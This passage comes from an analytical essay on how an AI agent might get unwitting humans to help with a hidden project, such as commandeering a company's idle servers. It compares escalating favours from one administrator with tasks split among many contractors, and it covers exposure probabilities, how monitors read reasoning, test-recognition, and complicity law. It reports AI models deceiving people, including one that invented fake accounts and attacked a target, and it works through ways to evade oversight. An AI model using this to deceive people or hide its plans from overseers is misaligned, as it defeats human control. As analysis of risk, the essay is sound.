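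Fake accounts could also reduce the number of helpers an AI needs when it splits up a project. In the idle-servers example, contractors supply the parts of a fictitious customer. An AI that can invent a referee or a satisfied client on its own needs to hire people only for tasks that require a physical presence or a legal name.

The test conditions were unusual, with internet access available to the model and its cybersecurity safeguards off, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in normal use. But the institute's follow-up suggests that the behaviour was not simply a misunderstanding. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty"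 in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

This deception is much more serious than the one in the TaskRabbit episode. When a paid worker asked GPT-4 a question about a task researchers had given it, GPT-4 lied. Claude Mythos 5 invented several people to influence someone who had not been hired and had no reason to expect a test.

### What AI makes cheaper

Escalation takes a human requester time, because they have to remember what the helper has agreed to, wait long enough between requests, and think of a reason for each request that suits the helper. Israeli authorities believed that Iran's handlers failed partly because they hurried. An AI agent can do other work while it waits a week between messages, and it can give each helper individual attention that a human handler with dozens of recruits can't.

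An AI system can also try the same approach on many people at once. If a sequence of five requests works on only a third of helpers, an AI that tried it on ten people at ten different companies would succeed with at least one of them about 98% of the time, provided their decisions were independent. But on average, nearly seven of the ten would refuse at some point, and each would then have a reason to tell someone.

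An AI's memory can be unreliable. One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna dismissed the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. An AI that similarly forgot which story it had told the administrator could contradict that story in a single message and undo three months of careful requests.

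Better record-keeping might solve this, but the software around the model has to provide it. Zhu and Cai distinguish between the text of the current conversation, a memory of past events and a task record that survives an interruption, and point out that a system can have one without the others. Similarly, waiting has little downside for an agent only if the agent is still running when the wait is over. If the company replaces the model or clears its memory in the tenth week, the earlier favours are wasted.

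Compartmentalization requires planning, hiring and coordination. The Khan network had to find a suitable factory, agree on an order with it and keep Tinner there for about 18 months. JURIST argues that an AI agent could produce hundreds of small tasks for hundreds of anonymous workers in the time it takes a person to write an email. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to find out someone's daily routine. The agent gives each worker one ordinary thing to observe, and only the agent and its user see the answers together.

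Parts of this already exist separately. The account that posted a listing every 28 seconds shows how quickly software can advertise work, Andon's agents have carried out interviews, and the program that collected answers from phone calls could combine those answers without a person reading them. Nobody has shown all of these working together in a harmful project.

A divided project usually needs a few people who know its purpose, because unforeseen problems require judgement about the goal. The biggest change with an AI requester may be that it could do this job itself, answering every contractor's questions at any hour while remaining the only participant that knew the purpose. This would work better for information than for machine parts, because Tinner could inspect a component by hand, whereas an AI has to rely on what a contractor photographs or describes. On RentAHuman, 37% of the tasks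 that YeckehZaare studied included a request for a photograph as proof.

Even if planning takes the AI little effort, the workers can still make mistakes. If each of the dozen contractors in the idle-servers example had a 95% chance of doing the errand correctly, all twelve would get it right only about 54% of the time. The AI could hire replacements, but it would first have to notice which errand had gone wrong. Zhu and Cai find much stronger evidence that agents have gained new ways to act than that they can reliably finish a job or recover from mistakes.

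Paying people is also still an obstacle. A lawyer who tried to register with RentAHuman from Iran reported in JURIST that the site settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and that paid tasks were not available there. An AI with no legal identity needs to use someone else's account, whether or not the owner knows what the AI is buying.

AI probably helps compartmentalization more than escalation. The main difficulty with compartmentalization was managing many people, and agents are taking over that kind of work. Escalation with one helper never took much effort. Its main difficulty is that the helper may refuse, and AI makes refusal less likely only to the extent that it is more persuasive than a human requester.

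### Would the developers notice the plan?

To hide its purpose from a worker, an AI seems to need to work out what the worker would object to. Many models write out their reasoning in words, so a developer may be able to read this planning. In the TaskRabbit test, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and the researchers saw this. A long escalation should leave even more evidence, because the AI would need notes on what each person had agreed to and what to ask for next.

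This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that schemes for months without leaving a trace. It is weaker against compartmentalization, because an agent's ordinary planning can split up the work without any deceptive reasoning. The harmful goal may still appear somewhere in what the agent writes, but a reader would have to consider the purpose of the whole plan to find it, since steps such as renting a mailbox or ordering a logo would not look suspicious.

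Requests could also escalate without a plan. The AI in the idle-servers example might ask for an extra hour because a job really needs one, then ask to make the extension permanent because jobs keep overrunning. If it first thought of a false capacity report in the last week, there would be no plan to discover before then. No experiment has shown this, but the requests would look the same to the administrator whether or not the AI had intended the last one from the start.

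Somebody also has to read the reasoning and act on it. The company that develops a model often doesn't run it, and may never see what the model writes for a customer. Andon Labs had the logs of Luna's conversations and a special interest in how the agent behaved, yet the lateness went on for many shifts before the company intervened. It may have waited on purpose, to see what Luna would do. A business that used an agent to save on management would have less reason to read the logs.

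Testing a model before release could reveal such tendencies earlier, but the results are becoming harder to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute tested newer Claude models in the fake-accounts scenario, the models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The attacks may have become less frequent because the models were better behaved or because they were better at recognising a test. Asking a model what it thinks of the plan would not show which explanation is right, since Claude Mythos 5 often called the attack harmful and carried it out anyway.

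## Which strategy is more likely to be exposed

Nobody knows how often either strategy is exposed, because projects that stayed hidden are missing from the record. A simple model can still show what makes one strategy more likely to be exposed than the other, though its probabilities are illustrative and no study has measured them.

### A simple model

Suppose an AI makes k requests to one helper, and each request carries an independent chance h of exposure. The project then stays hidden with probability (1 − h)^k. If the AI instead splits the work among n helpers, and each has an independent chance s of working out what their part is for and reporting it, the project stays hidden with probability (1 − s)^n.

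Escalation has about a 66% chance of staying hidden if the AI makes eight requests to the administrator, each with a 5% chance of exposure. Compartmentalization has about a 67% chance if the AI uses forty contractors, each with a 1% chance of exposure. The results are close because each request is five times as risky as each contractor, but there are five times as many contractors as requests.

This estimate leaves out the chance that someone connects two fragments. Forty fragments make 780 pairs, and if each pair has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project, the chance of staying hidden falls from 67% to about 31%.

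| Helpers | Pairs of fragments | Stays hidden, ignoring linking | Stays hidden, with linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 89% | 83% |
| 20 | 190 | 82% | 68% |
| 40 | 780 | 67% | 31% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 45% | 2% |

Doubling the number of helpers roughly quadruples the number of pairs. At these rates, linking is a minor risk in a small project, is as likely to expose the project as individual reports at about 21 helpers, and makes exposure almost certain at 80. In the idle-server example, the administrator's five requests would stay hidden about 77% of the time, and the dozen contractors' work would stay hidden slightly more often.

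The pairs are probably not independent, though, because a fraud analyst at a payment company who can see two of the fragments can often see ten. Suppose the 780 pairs fall into 78 groups of ten, and anyone who connects one pair in a group connects them all. If each pair still has a 0.1% chance of being connected, the project stays hidden about 92% of the time. The number of people who can compare fragments therefore matters more than the number of pairs, and those people also have to tell a real link from a false alarm.

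### Bigger steps and quiet refusals

The model assigns the same risk to all eight requests, although asking for a false report is riskier than asking for an extra hour. Suppose the risk rises from 1% for the first request to 14% for the last, and still averages 5%. The chance of getting through all eight stays at about 66%, but the chance of getting through the first five rises from 77% to 89%. Most failures would come late, after the AI has obtained some small favours but before it gets what it most wanted.

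If the AI took smaller steps, it would have to make more requests, and each one would give the helper another occasion to mention the matter to someone. Suppose each request carries a 1% risk of exposure however small it is, plus a risk that grows with the square of the step's size. The square is a guess, though it fits the low-ball studies, in which large increases did much worse than small ones. If eight steps carry a 5% risk each, covering the same distance in four steps gives the AI a 47% chance of staying hidden. Sixteen steps give 72%, and 32 give 67%. Smaller steps therefore help only until the fixed risk of the extra requests outweighs the benefit.

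A helper may refuse a request without reporting it. The 5% risk per request could mean that 20% of requests are refused and a quarter of those refusals are reported. If the first refusal ends the project, the AI gets through all eight requests only 17% of the time. It is exposed 21% of the time, and in the other 62% a helper refuses but tells nobody, so most of the projects that stay hidden have failed.

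An unreported refusal does much less damage to the AI's project when the work is split among many people. If 4% of contractors refuse and a quarter of those report it, the AI can expect one or two refusals among forty contractors, and it can hire someone else for those errands. If it relies on one administrator who refuses, it may have no other administrator to ask.

There is a little evidence on how many paid helpers refuse. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, used one online task to hire crowdworkers to attack another, and roughly a third were willing. If two thirds of helpers refused, almost any plan with forty essential helpers would fail. But those experiments tested willingness to do harm, and a contractor given an ordinary proofreading job has much less reason to refuse.

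### Warnings that reach everyone

One news story can alert many helpers at once. If each person has a 10% chance of seeing it, the administrator probably won't, but there is about a 99% chance that at least one of forty contractors will.

A contractor who sees the story still has to recognise her own task in it. The person who drew the logo might not connect her work with a report about a fake customer, whereas a report about an AI that talks office staff into bending the rules describes everything that has happened to the administrator. But if just one in twenty of the contractors who saw the story recognised their part and reported it, the chance of exposure would be about 18%. With the administrator, it would be at most 10%, even if she was certain to recognise herself.

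Contractors can also recognise an errand months after finishing it, even if the AI has stopped sending them work.

### How much one report gives away

The administrator could show her manager every request in order, and she knows which system sent them. A contractor could report one errand and the name of a client that exists only on paper, so many contractors' reports would lead nowhere. If only one report in five led anyone to the project, forty contractors would work without exposing it 92% of the time, ignoring the chance that someone links their errands. Including that chance lowers the figure to 42%.

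*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) presents an economic model of how much a criminal group loses when the authorities find one member. In the model, members can hold information about one another, which helps keep everyone cooperating. But if the authorities detect one member, they also detect anyone whose information that member holds.

In one of their examples, each such link has a benefit of 1 and each detection causes a loss of 2. Ann and Bob each have a one in four chance of detection. If Bob holds Ann's information, the link does extra harm only when the authorities find Bob and would otherwise have missed Ann, so its expected loss is 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 3/8. This is less than the benefit, so the group gains by making the link. When all members are about equally easy to detect, the best structure is either no links or isolated pairs. If some are much harder to detect than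 others, it can be better for one or two of the safest members to hold information on the most exposed.

Contractors who work for a fee don't need leverage over one another, so each can work without knowing about the others. Only the AI's own task records would reveal all of them at once.

### How long real secrets last

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of how long groups keep secrets. Grimes wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would soon come out. He assumes that each of N conspirators has the same small chance p of leaking the secret in any year. The yearly rate of exposure is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the secret has come out after t years is 1 − e^(−t × rate).

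He estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People counted | Years hidden | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's (NSA's) PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
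| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a secret that about 2,500 people know has a 5% chance of coming out within five years. For the risk to stay that low over a century, no more than 125 people could know. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error that affects groups whose size changes, but it did not alter these figures.

The formula is unreliable for enormous groups because the yearly rate cannot exceed 1. However many people know, the chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks instead of years and got 20 weeks for 2.1 million telecoms employees, with essentially the same leak rate. For groups of a few thousand or fewer, using weeks or years makes almost no difference.

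Even at the FBI rate, forty people who all knew a secret would have only about a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. In the illustrative model, there is a 33% chance that at least one of forty contractors reports something, before any linking. The contractors' rate may be higher partly because they are strangers to the requester, whereas most of the people Grimes counted worked for the institution that had the secret. His figures also leave out recruitment, when a person who dislikes what they hear can still walk away. But a contractor knows far less and may have nothing to leak.

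Grimes accepts that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count as conspirators. In a perfectly divided project no helper has that knowledge, so his model would predict no leaks from the helpers. It also leaves out discovery by outsiders, who do much of the linking. His numbers therefore apply better to the administrator, once she understands what she is part of, than to the contractors.

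Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes's estimates of leak rates are uninformative. Grimes had to use conspiracies that were exposed, and nobody can count the ones that weren't, so real leak rates may be lower. He also counted whole workforces, although most NSA employees probably knew nothing about PRISM, and this makes the people who did know seem less likely to leak than they were. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks the second is larger. Hagen essentially replies that there is no way to tell which is larger.

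Hagen also objects to Grimes's use of 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin was available and withholding it became indefensible, but doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Using the full 40 years would cut the Tuskegee leak rate by more than a third.

Another of Hagen's objections matters more for unwitting helpers. Grimes assumes that any leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, but several people had tried to expose these conspiracies and failed. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013. In the Tuskegee case, a group of Black professionals sent an editorial to two national newspapers and nothing happened. The administrator would at least have the AI's messages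 as evidence, while a contractor who finds a mailbox odd would have almost none.

The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, points out that the whistleblowers in all three scandals came across the wrongdoing without taking part in it. A conspiracy may also include "lackeys, goons or even unwitting conspirators" who never learn its aim. If Dentith is right, a count of helpers leaves out some of the people most likely to expose a project. In the idle-servers example, these people would include the administrator's colleagues and whoever handles the fake customer's booking.

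### Secrecy and coordination

People who rarely talk to each other are harder to catch together, but they also have more trouble coordinating. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner's *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993) examined this tradeoff among 40 manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, that fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment in the United States in the 1950s. It compared the conspiracies for switchgear, transformers and turbines.

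Lawful businesses tend to decentralise complex work and run simple work through a hierarchy. According to Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, the price-fixers did the opposite. Switchgear and transformer orders were routine, so the participants could largely organise themselves, with a buffer between the senior and junior levels. Turbine deals involved harder and more ambiguous decisions, so they needed central coordination.

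Courts were more likely to convict participants in the decentralised conspiracies, and also participants who had direct contact with many others. In the centralised turbine conspiracy, top executives were at greater risk. But all three conspiracies had already been exposed, so the verdicts don't show which structure stays secret longest.

Later evidence suggests that conspirators usually put coordination ahead of secrecy when the two conflict. Jaspers (2019), in *Strong by concealment?*, studied 14 Dutch cartels whose members the competition authority had fined. One cartel used code names for its municipal customers. When a firm reported its offers, the others could not work out which places it meant, and they exchanged 12 faxes to clear it up, leaving more written evidence than if they had used plain language.

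The cartels lasted about five years on average, and the bigger ones were not exposed sooner. From the figures Jaspers gives, the seven with the most firms lasted 5.8 years on average and the seven with the fewest lasted 4.8. Fourteen cases are too few to show that size doesn't raise the risk of exposure, and the sample leaves out cartels that the authority never found or couldn't prove. Jaspers thinks the cartels survived mainly because they were part of normal business life, with trade associations and meetings that gave competitors an innocent reason to talk. A gig platform similarly gives an AI an innocent reason to ask strangers to run errands.

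Cartel members knew what they were doing and had to agree on it among themselves. Contractors taking instructions from an AI never need to speak to each other, which removes much of the conflict, but workers who do not know the purpose can still make mistakes.

### Which projects suit which strategy

Escalation suits a project that needs access or skills few people have. Only the administrator and perhaps a few colleagues can release the machines, and the AI can't divide that step into forty harmless tasks. She also understands the system, so she can deal with problems that a contractor with a page of instructions couldn't.

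However, getting help from people with rare skills does not always require escalation. The machinists at SCOPE did precise work that most people can't, but the order looked innocent, so nobody had to make them gradually more willing. Escalation is useful when no innocent-looking request would get what the project needs.

Compartmentalization suits a project that needs many ordinary tasks done, each of which thousands of people could do. If the contractor drawing the logo drops out, another can take over. The tasks can also be done at the same time, whereas the experiments on escalating requests suggest that one person needs a pause between requests. An AI that needed the machines within a week might find a dozen contractors in time, but it probably couldn't take the administrator through five requests.

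Speed matters because many projects need to stay secret only until they have succeeded. Hagen takes this point from the philosopher David Coady, who uses it to argue that a project that is exposed has not necessarily failed. A contractor who works out the truth a year later cannot undo a theft that took a week. But an AI that took control of a company's servers would have to keep control of them, and every additional month would give someone another chance to notice.

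Large projects split among many helpers are also easier to expose, because the helpers' tasks can be linked. Splitting therefore works best for projects that need more help than one person can give but not dozens of strangers.

### Combining the two

A single project may need both ordinary errands and one person's special access. If the AI used its dozen contractors and also made all five requests to the administrator, its chance of staying hidden would fall to about 64%, because either strategy could expose it. Combining them makes more sense if one reduces the need for the other. For example, once the contractors have created a convincing customer, the administrator may only have to approve a booking that looks normal. With two requests to her instead of five, the chance of staying hidden rises to about 75%.

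It is less clear that the AI gains by giving a reliable contractor more work. Suppose twenty people each do two of the forty errands. Fewer people could then report something, but each could compare two errands directly. At the rates used above, this helps the AI only if a contractor with two errands has less than about a 1% chance of connecting them and reporting it. The Russian networks also reused recruits while keeping them apart, but this separation did not make up for intelligence officers' mistakes. *Russia’s low-level agents* found that the officers' careless security made it harder for Moscow to claim ignorance.

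### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

In the best-known combined case, the helpers repeated the same small task several times without learning what it was for. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, as he waited at Kuala Lumpur's international airport for a flight home to Macau. He had seizures and died within two hours, according to DW's *The Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2018). The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, both said they had believed they were taking part in a hidden-camera television prank.

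Siti later told the South China Morning Post how she was recruited. A man she knew as James paid her 500 ringgit, a little over $100, for each prank. He spoke neither English nor Indonesian, so they communicated through Google Translate. She liked him, and she thought the work would let her leave her old life behind.

She then flew to Phnom Penh, Cambodia, where James handed her over to a "Mr Chang", who spoke fluent Indonesian. His real name was Hong Song-hac, and both men were North Korean agents. They apparently expected Kim to pass through the airport there. When he changed his plans, Siti played two pranks on strangers instead, for nearly $600, and as far as she could tell, nothing had gone wrong.

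Doan had a different recruiter. A friend who owned a bar told the Vietnamese police that the recruiter was Ri Ji-hyon, the South China Morning Post reported from the trial. Radio Free Asia's *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says* describes Doan practising at an airport in Vietnam two weeks before the killing. The defence said both women had been paid for similar pranks in shopping malls and airports, according to the Gulf Times.

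If the women were telling the truth, the handlers had avoided the main weakness of escalation, which is that recruits tend to balk when a request is much worse than the last one. The final prank looked just like the others. The only difference was a substance that made it a murder, and the women did not know what the substance was. The earlier pranks also made the cover story more believable than any explanation could have, because each time the women had been paid and nobody had been hurt.

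The prosecution disputed this, arguing that the women's behaviour at the airport showed they knew they had poison on their hands (Detrick 2017, *The Two Women Accused of Assassinating Kim Jong-nam Return to Scene*). The rehearsals do not settle the matter, because an assassin who knew the plan would also have had reason to practise, and much of the evidence about them came from the defence. Still, Doan wore a T-shirt with "LOL" on it, which seems unlikely for someone who expected to commit a murder in front of security cameras.

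No court decided what the women knew. By August 2018, 34 witnesses had testified, most of them called by prosecutors, but the murder charge against Siti was dropped and the court freed her on 11 March 2019. The Fiji Times' *Murder at the airport* reports that Doan pleaded guilty to causing harm by dangerous means, was sentenced to three years and four months, and left prison early for good behaviour. The Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* attributes the end of the murder case to backroom negotiations between governments, so the way the case ended is not evidence that prosecutors had come to believe the women.

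The exposure was quick and fairly complete, but it came after Kim was dead. Cameras had filmed the attack, the police soon arrested both women, and Malaysia charged four North Koreans alongside them. North Korea denied any involvement, and the four men were still at large while the two women stood trial and faced the death penalty.

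## When an unwitting helper becomes responsible

Cameras had recorded the actions of Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong, so the murder case against them depended on what they knew. *Complicity* means sharing the blame for a wrong that is mainly someone else's. Philosophers and courts disagree about how much a helper must know to be complicit. They mostly excuse helpers who could not have known about the wrong, but are divided over those who could have found out.

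### Is unwitting help complicity?

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks complicity depends on intention. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) holds everyone who took part in the bombing of Dresden accountable for the firestorm, because each had a *participatory intention*, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. On this view, it doesn't matter whether any one person's part made a difference. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, repeats Kutz's example of two friends, one buying wine and the other cheese, both for the same picnic.

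The contractor who proofreads a letter in the idle-servers example has no such intention. She means to correct the letter and collect her fee, and she knows of no larger plan.

But people can't escape Kutz's test by describing their jobs narrowly. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also uses them to make land mines. He is complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. Another is Miriam, a pacifist whose university research has military funding and will probably help produce weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz argues that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

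Proofreading makes sense without any larger project, and so does the administrator's first favour, letting a job run for an extra hour. But the only reason to sign the false capacity report is to hide the machines, so by then she would have a participatory intention, even if she told herself otherwise.

Pauer-Studer objects that this test relies too much on psychology, because some people can believe a comfortable description of their work indefinitely. She would ask instead whether the description fits the standards of the person's role. The administrator fails that test too. A capacity report is supposed to show the company its capacity, so signing a false one can't count as just doing her job.

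Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on what the helper contributed. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of their book, defines complicity as a secondary causal contribution to someone else's wrong. The helper need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, but the book itself, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), requires that she "knew (or could and should have known)" that she might be contributing to something wrong.

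The words in brackets make the administrator complicit earlier than she would be on Kutz's view. She can't intend to take part in a project she hasn't noticed, but she can be at fault for not noticing it. When the AI asks her to reserve machines for vaguely described maintenance, she could ask what the maintenance is, and knowing what the servers are doing is part of her job. Lawson (2013) takes a position between the two, extending Kutz's principle to cover people who knowingly take part as well as those who intend to.

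*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's ideas to fertility doctors. A doctor who encourages patients to buy an ineffective treatment bears some responsibility if someone in that job could reasonably be expected to know that it doesn't work. If a company has hidden the evidence, the doctor can't be expected to know. Likewise, the contractors can't be expected to know what they are contributing to, because the AI has hidden the rest of the project from them.

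Lepora and Goodin also have a formula for blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, sets out:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the helper's responsibility, which depends on how freely she acted and what she knew. B is how bad the wrong is, C is the size of her contribution, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A contractor who could not have known about the project has an R of zero and bears no blame, however terrible the project is. R is also zero for a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, so a helper who acts under threat bears less blame than one who acts for money.

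Suppose the administrator and the contractor who drew the logo both knew everything, acted freely and didn't care whether the AI succeeded. R would be 1 for both and S would be zero. Hardly anyone else can release the machines, while thousands of people can draw a logo. If the administrator's contribution therefore counts as 0.9 and the contractor's as 0.1, she bears nine times as much blame. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the helper who is hardest to replace bears the most blame.

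Being replaceable may not reduce a helper's blame at all. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines hundreds of criminals who together give far more money than they need to hire an assassin. No single donation was needed, yet every donor seems responsible for the murder. He thinks Kutz is on the right track here, because an account based on causes struggles to explain why each donor is responsible. Similarly, a contractor who knew the plan could not excuse herself by saying that someone else would have drawn the logo.

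### When the helper is an innocent agent

Under the criminal-law doctrine of *innocent agency*, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is guilty of the crime, and the unknowing person is not. Krook illustrates this with *Saunders and Archer*, an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder. If Siti and Doan really thought they were playing a prank, the agents who prepared them for it were the murderers of Kim Jong-nam.

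A mistaken belief can also make someone an innocent agent. In *Cogan and Leak*, a husband deceived his friend into believing that his wife consented to sex with the friend. A jury convicted the friend of rape (Krook incorrectly writes that he was never charged). The Court of Appeal later quashed the friend's conviction because of his belief but upheld the husband's. A helper whom the law regards as innocent may therefore still be arrested, tried and convicted.

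Most of the contractors would not carry out a crime themselves, so the question would be whether they were accessories, people who assist or encourage someone else's crime. Under English law, as the UK Supreme Court restated it in *R v Jogee* (2016), an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it criminal.

The judgment cites *Johnson v Youden* (1950), which closely resembles the contractors' case. A builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum and took the extra money in advance. Two partners in the law firm that handled the sale didn't know about the payment. Magistrates convicted them of aiding the offence, but a higher court quashed the convictions. Like the proofreader, they did ordinary work without knowing the fact that would have shown them it was part of a crime.

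However, a helper can be guilty without knowing every detail. In another case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, a man guided a car to a country inn for a paramilitary group. He was convicted because he knew the people in the car were planning a violent attack, even though he did not know they would use a bomb. Similarly, a contractor who knew the customer was part of a fraud could not escape guilt by saying nobody had told her which company would lose its servers.

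Courts differ on whether a helper must also want the crime to succeed. Bazargan-Forward cites a US judge, Learned Hand, who held in 1938 that the helper must, while others think knowledge is enough. English law separates intention from desire, so someone who supplies a weapon can intend to help a criminal without caring whether he uses it. In the escalation case, the administrator probably doesn't want the AI to have the machines. She wants to avoid trouble, so under Hand's rule she might not be criminally liable.

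### Turning a blind eye

Courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge, because otherwise a helper could protect herself by refusing to look. The leading US test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011).

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a fryer made by the French firm SEB, using one it had bought in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its product was a copy. The lawyer found no problem, and Pentalpha began supplying a US retailer. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known about SEB's patent, but the Court decided that a jury could treat it as having known.

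Under *Global-Tech*, a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. This excludes a reckless person, who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person, who should have known of the risk but didn't. *Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law.

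Few contractors would meet this narrow test. A contractor who wonders why a firm with no website needs a mailbox is suspicious, but that is weaker than believing that a crime is highly probable. Deciding not to look the firm up may not count as deliberate action either. The administrator would come much closer to meeting the test if she suspected what the reserved machines were running and had the usage alerts turned off.

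Elimelech Stern might have had a better defence under the US test. The Jerusalem court relied on his suspicions and his failure to act on them, whereas a US court would have looked for something he did to avoid finding out. Lepora and Goodin's standard is broader than either because it includes people who suspected nothing but should have.

### Why escalation creates guilt and compartmentalization avoids it

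Escalation makes the administrator more likely to be guilty in two ways. As the requests grow, she has more reason to suspect the AI, so it is harder to say that she could not have known. The acts she is asked to carry out also get worse. Signing a false report may be an offence in itself, and then a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that she knew what the AI wanted the machines for.

The contractors' acts are lawful, and they learn little about the project from finishing an errand. They could be guilty only through their connection to someone else's crime, and they don't know about that crime. The table shows how the philosophical and legal tests apply to both kinds of helper. The legal column is a rough guide, since the answer would depend on the country and the facts.

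| Act | Intends to take part in the wrong | Contributes, and should have known | Likely criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator extends a job by an hour | No | No | None |
| Administrator makes the extension permanent | No | Probably not | None |
| Administrator reserves machines for vague maintenance | Probably not | Probably | None, unless wilfully blind |
| Administrator approves a request meant for her manager | Possibly | Yes | Unlikely, though she could lose her job |
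| Administrator signs the false report | Yes | Yes | Possible, for the report itself |
| Contractor proofreads the letter | No | No | None |
| Contractor copies details into the customer form | No | Only if they were obviously false | None, unless she knew or was wilfully blind |

The administrator's guilt then helps the AI by giving her a reason to keep quiet. She could tell her manager everything after the second request with little to fear, but after the fifth she would have to admit to a false report. Unless the company or the police protected people who reported themselves, she might think it safer to say nothing.

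Her decision depends on how guilty she thinks she is. People who are not lawyers may not know what makes a helper legally guilty, so she could stay silent out of fear even if her favours broke no law.

A contractor who later works out the truth has done nothing wrong and can report it freely. If she stays silent while the project continues, she may become complicit from that point on. *Making sense of it all* applies Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity to the case of He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first genome-edited babies. It suggests that people he had told about the experiment may share some of the blame because they said nothing. On that account, though, silence has to contribute to the wrong, for example by reassuring the wrongdoer that nobody will report it. The contractor's silence can't reassure an AI that doesn't know she has found out.

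### Krook's responsibility gap

Innocent agency puts the blame on whoever directed the helper, but if an AI directed her, no court can convict it. Krook calls the result a *responsibility gap*, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In the pyramid-scheme example, the user asked only to make money, the developer didn't foresee the scheme and the hired workers may not have understood it, so possibly nobody is guilty of the crime. According to JURIST, the person who set up the agent may also never have written or reviewed the unlawful instruction, and could not have predicted it.

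Krook tries to measure the liability gap by looking at four parties (the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker) in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, the party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, depending on what they knew or intended, and is not liable in nine. This count makes the gap look bigger than it is, because five of the nine are the AI itself, which appears once in every scenario. A gap exists only when none of the four parties in a scenario is liable, and a user who tells an agent to rob a bank is liable.

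Organisations made up entirely of people can create a similar problem. *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine* describes a hypothetical company whose managers keep information separate, so that nobody has the state of mind required for fraud. Each manager also believes that the others' actions make the real difference, so may lack the belief required for the offence of assisting a crime. An AI that divides up work could produce the same ignorance without any manager choosing it.

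The gap might even protect some helpers who knew what they were doing. Krook says that a knowing worker can be an accessory even though the AI can't be convicted, because English courts can sometimes convict an accessory when the main offender goes free. But the main offender is normally a person in those cases, so if only software did the wrongful act, a defence lawyer could argue that there was no crime to assist.

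Bazargan-Forward offers a reason to reject that argument. He compares asking a friend to kill someone, when there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it, with building a machine that has a 60% chance of killing that person. In either case, if the victim dies, the person who made the request or built the machine is liable because he culpably caused the death. A contractor who knowingly helps an AI would likewise be liable for what she helps to cause, whatever the AI's legal status. A court might not accept this philosophical argument.

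### Two corrections to the English law

Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985) to decide when a criminal user is responsible for a further crime by the AI. Under that ruling, someone who joined in one crime was guilty of another if they foresaw that their partner might commit it. The UK Supreme Court rejected this rule in *Jogee*. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the person intended to help with the further crime if the occasion arose.

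Suppose a user asks an AI to commit a small fraud and realises that it might also break into a bank's computers. Under the old rule, that realisation alone could have made the user guilty of the break-in. The prosecution now has to prove intention, so the gap is slightly wider than Krook's analysis suggests. The same change protects a helper who knowingly joins in something minor. But someone who takes part in an unlawful act that obviously risks some physical harm can still be guilty of manslaughter if a person dies.

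Citing a 2006 Law Commission report, Krook also says that hired workers would generally be immune if the user gave up the planned crime. Parliament has since changed the law through the Serious Crime Act 2007, which the *Jogee* judgment describes. The Act makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while intending to assist it, or while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help, even if the crime never takes place. A contractor who knows nothing about the planned crime still commits no offence, and there is a defence for people who acted reasonably given what they believed.

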